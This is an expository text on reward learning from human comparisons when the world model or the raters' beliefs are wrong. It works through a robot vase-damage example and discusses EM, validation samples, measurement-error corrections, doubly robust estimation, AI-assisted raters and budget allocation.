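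The last row is closest to the theorem's belief error. An example would be a reward model that receives only the end of a long conversation when the raters had read all of it.

The annotation experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to the relabelling test. Its annotators produced much more useful labels when they could look things up, which suggests that missing information was a limit. But better tools can reduce both careless errors and shared misjudgments. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each, because it had no set of pairs that annotators without tools labelled repeatedly.

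## Ways to reduce the error that more comparisons leave

The program in the damage example learned half the true penalty for a broken vase because it assumed that its sensor was right 90 percent of the time, when the true figure was 70 percent. No number of comparisons can correct that assumption, but recordings that nobody has judged sometimes can, and so can a person who checks the vase. Other remedies correct the preference model or give the raters better information. These remedies differ in the resources they require and the errors they leave.

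### Learning the world model from unlabelled trajectories

A robot can record its actions and observations all day without anyone judging them. If the recordings included the hidden states, we could estimate the world model mostly by counting, for example, how often the alarm sounded when the vase was broken. Because the states are missing, Zolnouri and Cayci use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for incomplete data. It repeats two operations.

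1. Use the current world model to compute the probability of each hidden state at every moment of every trajectory. Unlike the belief filter, this calculation also uses later observations. If the alarm keeps sounding afterwards, the vase was probably already broken.
2. Adjust the world model so that it fits those probabilities better.

Their version takes one gradient step in the second operation instead of fully refitting the model. It scales the step in each direction by how much information known states would give about the parameters, and it estimates that amount beforehand from a separate pilot sample.

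Theorem 5.6 describes the result for M trajectories. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the world model after t steps is at most

(κ_EM)^t × (starting error) + 1/√M,

where κ_EM is a number below 1. More computation removes the first term, but only more trajectories reduce the second.

The theorem assumes α < 1, the same stability condition as the belief bound. It also requires the observations to contain some information about every parameter, and they can lack it for the damage sensor's reliability. With one reading per vase and even odds of damage, half of the readings are "damage" whether the sensor is right 70 or 90 percent of the time, so even a million unlabelled trajectories contain no information about its reliability.

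A second, independent reading of each vase solves this. Two readings agree 58 percent of the time if the sensor is 70 percent reliable and 82 percent of the time if it is 90 percent reliable. About 360 trajectories with two readings each would determine the reliability as precisely as 200 inspections of the vase. But if dust on the sensor makes both readings wrong together, the agreement rate overstates the reliability, and more trajectories make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

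EM must also start close to the correct solution. A sensor that is right 30 percent of the time produces the same 58 percent agreement, with the meanings of "broken" and "whole" swapped, and EM will converge to that solution if it starts near it.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the procedure on worlds with 25 hidden states, 15 actions and 25 possible observations. They kept five randomly generated worlds that met the theorem's conditions and ran ten trials on each. Every trial used 80,000 trajectories of 200 steps, plus 25,000 for the pilot sample. After 20 steps of EM, the median error fell to about 0.42 of its starting value. An idealised version that approximates unlimited data reached 0.29, removing about 6 percent of the remaining error per EM step. The two error curves were close at first, then the finite-data curve levelled off, as the theorem predicts.

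The 16 million recorded steps removed a little over half of the starting error. That fraction would probably have been larger from a worse starting point, because the data would have limited the final error to about the same level. The screening matters more, because it means the experiment shows only that the procedure can work where its conditions hold, not how often they hold.

### What a better world model does for the reward

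Corollary 6.11 of Zolnouri and Cayci connects EM to the learned reward. It substitutes the bound on the world model's error into the bound on beliefs, and the result into the reward theorem. This lets us trace how the number of EM trajectories, M, affects the bound on the learned reward. These trajectories must be separate from the preference data, and about as long as the compared ones or longer.

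1. After enough steps, the error in the world model shrinks as 1/√M.
2. The main term in the bound on the belief error ε_b is proportional to the world model's error, so it also shrinks as 1/√M.
3. The two terms of the reward bound that more comparisons don't reduce are proportional to √ε_b, so they shrink only as the fourth root of M.

Halving that floor therefore takes 16 times as many trajectories, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many. These figures leave out the parts of ε_b that depend on the length T of the compared trajectories. One of those parts does not involve the world model, so at a fixed length the guaranteed floor never reaches zero.

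The fourth root understates how much extra recordings help. In the damage example, the bias is proportional to the error in the sensor's reliability when that error is small, so it shrinks as 1/√M. Quadrupling the number of trajectories therefore halves the bias. The alternative split of the gradient, which gave a bias proportional to ε_b, leads to the same 1/√M rate in general.

Unlabelled trajectories require no rater time, but processing them takes computation. The computation for one pass over the data grows with the square of the number of hidden states, so a world with 1,000 states takes 1,600 times as long per trajectory as one with 25. Zolnouri and Cayci mention networks that turn histories directly into beliefs, such as Deep Belief Markov Models and recurrent networks that can represent beliefs of almost any shape. Checking such a network's accuracy requires some cases in which the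 correct answer is known.

### Checking the true state in a sample of cases

The most direct remedy for a sensor that may be wrong is to inspect some vases and count how often it was right. With 200 inspections and a true reliability of 70 percent, the typical error in the estimated reliability is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 0.03. The program then uses the estimate q to compute a feature difference of 2q − 1 for each comparison, and with unlimited comparisons the weight converges to −0.4/(2q − 1). The weight is about −0.86 if the estimate is 0.03 too high and about −1.19 if it is 0.03 too low. The typical error in the weight is about 0.16, compared with 0.5 before.

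| Vases inspected | Typical error in the sensor's reliability | Typical error in the damage weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (the program assumes 90%) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.16 |
| 800 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

Epidemiologists call such a set of checked cases a validation sample. They need one because correcting for measurement error takes information beyond the main study's data, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* explains. According to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, repeating a diet questionnaire with some participants is usually enough if the error is random, but if it is systematic, some participants must also complete a different, more trustworthy measurement. Like the repeated questionnaire, the two sensor readings can't expose a fault that affects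 both of them, but an inspection can.

The most common way to use a validation sample is regression calibration, which replaces each measured value with the average true value among checked cases that had the same measurement. Suppose the program computes a 90 percent probability of damage for some trajectories, and inspections find a broken vase in 70 percent of those checked. The program then uses 70 percent for all trajectories where it had computed 90 percent. This correction doesn't require knowing which part of the world model was wrong. The corrected beliefs may still be coarse, but they are calibrated, and calibrated beliefs caused a bias of only about 1 percent in the earlier example with two kinds of sensor.

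*Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* generally recommends choosing the cases to inspect at random. It tested other methods in simulations for a study that used waist measurements in place of measurements of abdominal fat. Choosing extreme cases, or sampling separately within groups, slightly reduced the total error in some settings. But with regression calibration, these methods also increased the bias and made the confidence intervals less reliable.

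A correction can go badly wrong if the error rate differs between groups and the analysis assumes that it doesn't. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* includes data on sudden infant death in which interviews recorded an exposure imperfectly. In a validation sample of 428 people, the interviews missed about 40 percent of true exposures and recorded about 10 percent of the unexposed as exposed. For boys, the uncorrected odds of exposure were 1.9 times as high among the infants who died as among the others. Applying the same error rates to both groups raises that ratio to 4.4, while using each group's own rates lowers it to 1.6.

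The groups' error rates differed by only about seven percentage points, and much of that may be chance because so few cases were checked. The correction is sensitive to such a small difference because the exposure is rare and the interviews are unreliable. The same problem could arise with a robot whose sensor raises more false alarms when it drives fast. If the program corrects fast and slow trajectories using one average error rate, it will overestimate the damage caused by fast driving, which will also distort the weight on whatever fast driving achieves.

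### When nobody can check the true state

Sometimes researchers cannot inspect the hidden state, for example when it is what a user wanted last month. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* notes that both methods in its title can work without validation data if the researcher assumes a value for the variance of the random error.

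Simulation-extrapolation adds more noise to the inputs, refits the model at each noise level, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. Suppose the true slope of a straight line is 1, the input has a variance of 1, and the measurement noise has a variance of 0.5. The fitted slope is then 1/1.5, or 0.67. Adding noise with a variance of 0.5 lowers the slope to 0.50, and adding the same amount again lowers it to 0.40. A quadratic curve through these three points reaches 0.90 at zero noise. The method removes most of the bias here, but not all of it, because the true trend is not quadratic.

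An instrumental variable lets one correct for measurement noise without assuming how large the noise is. It is a second quantity that is related to the true input, has errors unrelated to those of the first measurement, and affects the outcome only through the true input. Another noisy measurement of the same input can serve as one. In linear regression, one divides the covariance between the outcome and the second measurement by the covariance between the two measurements. The noise in each measurement is unrelated to everything else, so it drops out of both covariances, and the ratio converges to the true slope. Preference learning uses logistic regression, where the ratio does not converge exactly to the true coefficient. The estimate is also very unstable if the second measurement is only weakly related to the true input.

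Neither method would help with the overtrusted damage sensor. The program's feature difference is always exactly twice the correct one, so there is no random scatter to remove. An instrumental variable would give the same halved weight, because doubling a measurement doubles its covariance with any other measurement. Correcting this error in scale requires a reference, such as an inspected vase.

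A successful correction also makes the estimate noisier, as *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out. In the damage example, correcting the sensor model doubles the sampling error, so the program needs four times as many comparisons to regain its earlier precision, but its estimates now center on the right value.

These methods are best understood for simple models. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) describes a blinded simulation study, still at the planning stage, that would compare methods for flexible, nonlinear models. A neural reward model is far more flexible than the models epidemiologists usually fit, so there is little basis yet for assuming that any of these corrections would work for it.

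### Protection against a wrong preference model

A different remedy applies when the program has an accurate record of what raters compared but uses the wrong formula for how they choose. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate how often raters would prefer a new policy's answers to those of the reference policy that wrote the answers in the dataset. One of the two ordinary ways to do this is to fit a preference model and average its predictions over the new policy's answers. The other is to average the raters' actual labels, giving more weight to answers the new policy produces more often than the reference policy did. This reweighting fails if the program has the wrong probabilities for the reference policy, which can easily happen when some other language model wrote the answers.

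Their estimator adds the reweighted average of the preference model's mistakes on real labels to the model's average prediction. Suppose the model predicts that raters will prefer the new policy's answers 50 percent of the time, but the true figure is 60 percent. If the weights are right, the reweighted mistakes average 10 points, which raises the estimate to 60 percent. If the preference model is right instead, its mistakes average zero under any weights, so the estimate is correct even when the weights are wrong. This is why the method is called doubly robust. When both parts are wrong, the remaining bias is at most proportional to the product of their errors, so halving either error halves this limit.

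Xu and colleagues tested this on artificial preferences between film reviews, where they knew the correct answer was 68.1 percent. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference policy wrong by using the language model from before fine-tuning. When both were wrong, the error hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons. It was much smaller when either one was right, and close to zero at 1,500 comparisons when both were. They also used the estimator to train chatbots. On a dialogue dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with the same preference model 57 percent of the time.

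The method does not repair wrong features. With the overtrusted damage sensor, the halved weight still predicts the raters' choices correctly, so the correction adds nothing and the penalty stays at half its true size. Reweighting also needs examples of what the new policy will do, and no trajectory in that dataset has a vase that is certain to be broken. The method also does not correct mistakes that the raters share, because it estimates what those raters prefer.

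### Giving the judges more information

If raters lack information, a program can try to model what they believed, or someone can give them the missing information. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a large test of the second approach at Google DeepMind. Their raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, rather than comparing answers, so the researchers could score their judgments against high-quality labels for 1,918 sentences.

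Individual raters working without help were right 75.1 percent of the time, and a majority vote with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence was right 80.6 percent of the time. If the raters' mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that many raters misjudged the same sentences, and adding raters does little to correct those errors.

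An AI system that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time overall, but only 60.5 percent of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. The human majority was right on 71.3 percent of those sentences. Using the human votes for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Jain and colleagues then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the AI's output and measured their accuracy on the same 280 sentences.

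| What the raters received | Effect on their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotations | Rose from 69.3% to 73.3% |
| Search results alone | No significant change |
| Quotations, reasoning and the AI's verdict | No significant change overall; better when the AI was right, worse when it was wrong |
| Two opposing arguments, as in a debate | No significant change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85 percent accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but they also followed the AI when it was wrong, which cancelled the gain. Showing raters only quotations raised accuracy from 71.3 percent without help to 79.3 percent when the AI was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This is a reason to show raters the evidence without the AI's conclusion when collecting preference data. Raters who copy an AI's verdict add its mistakes to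 the labels, and collecting more of their labels would reproduce those mistakes more precisely.

Combining the AI's confident answers with votes from raters who saw quotations gave the best overall accuracy, 91.3 percent. Part of the gain over 89.3 percent may come from practice, because many raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, individual raters without help were right 82.7 percent of the time, and the combined method without assistance reached 90.3 percent. By then, experience had given raters much of what the tool provided, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate.

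The annotation experiment behind Skywork-Reward-V2 is closer to reward learning. Its annotators gave more useful labels when they could look things up. Together, the two studies are fair evidence that missing information limits human judgments in practice, though neither measured how much of the remaining error raters shared.

AI-written critiques can also point out things a judge would miss. The 2026 conference of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, tried AI-written reviews alongside human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which participants rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. Human reviewers also reported that the AI raised points people would have struggled to catch and missed others that people would probably have caught. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether the critiques led to more accurate decisions.

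### Dividing a budget

Survey researchers face the same choice between more answers and better measurement. Liu (2026), in *Decision-theoretic recruitment and validation planning for depression surveys*, plans a survey that uses a short questionnaire to estimate how many people are depressed. The questionnaire misclassifies some people, and an earlier study had measured its error rates by interviewing 1,045 participants. The goal was a margin of error of 2 percentage points, but if the survey relied only on that study for the error rates, the margin could not fall below 2.9 points however many people it invited.

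Liu compared two ways of spending about 45,600 units, assuming that each invitation costs one unit and each validation interview costs five. Keeping the old validation study and inviting 40,334 people met the goal in 0.03 percent of simulations. Inviting 21,708 people and interviewing 4,778 for a new validation study met it in 53 percent.

The rule behind the second plan applies whenever the squared error is a sum of terms a/x, one for each kind of data, where x is the amount of that data and a is a constant. If each unit of that data costs c, the best amount is proportional to √(a/c), so spending on it is proportional to √(a·c).

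For the damage sensor, the squared error of the weight is roughly 26/N + 5.25/K, where N is the number of comparisons and K the number of vases inspected. If an inspection costs as much as 20 comparisons, the rule gives about ten comparisons per inspection, so two-thirds of the money goes to inspections. The table shows what a budget worth 6,000 comparisons can buy.

| Inspections | Comparisons | Typical error in the damage weight |
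|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 280 | 400 | 0.29 |

In a real project, a pilot study can give rough values for the constants. Refitting the reward on random subsets of the comparisons shows how much the fitted reward varies by chance. Refitting it with the sensor's reliability set to each end of its margin of error shows how much the reward depends on the world model.

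When the belief error is already small, money can be better spent on more comparisons than on more inspections, because inspections would not resolve close preferences. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined large datasets in which people compared the outputs of generative models, and found that most comparisons had small margins and needed far more judgments than researchers usually collect. For example, telling a 51 percent preference from an even split takes about 9,600 judgments at the usual 95 percent confidence.

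The square-root rule also assumes that the checked cases resemble the ones that matter. In one of Liu's simulations, the questionnaire wrongly flagged 20 percent of healthy people in the surveyed population, but only 14 percent in the population used for validation. The survey would then have put the rate of depression near 11 percent when the true rate was 2.7 percent. With the larger of Liu's two simulated budgets, all 10,000 confidence intervals were narrow enough to meet the goal, but none contained the true rate. Interviewing people from the surveyed population instead fixed this. A robot's owner should likewise inspect vases in the offices where the robot will work.

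Better tools for raters can reduce bias, but they raise the price of every comparison. If they double the price, the same budget buys half as many comparisons, which doubles the variance. In that case, tools that remove a bias completely are worth buying if the bias is larger than the current sampling error. If they remove only half of it, the bias must be more than about 1.2 times the sampling error.
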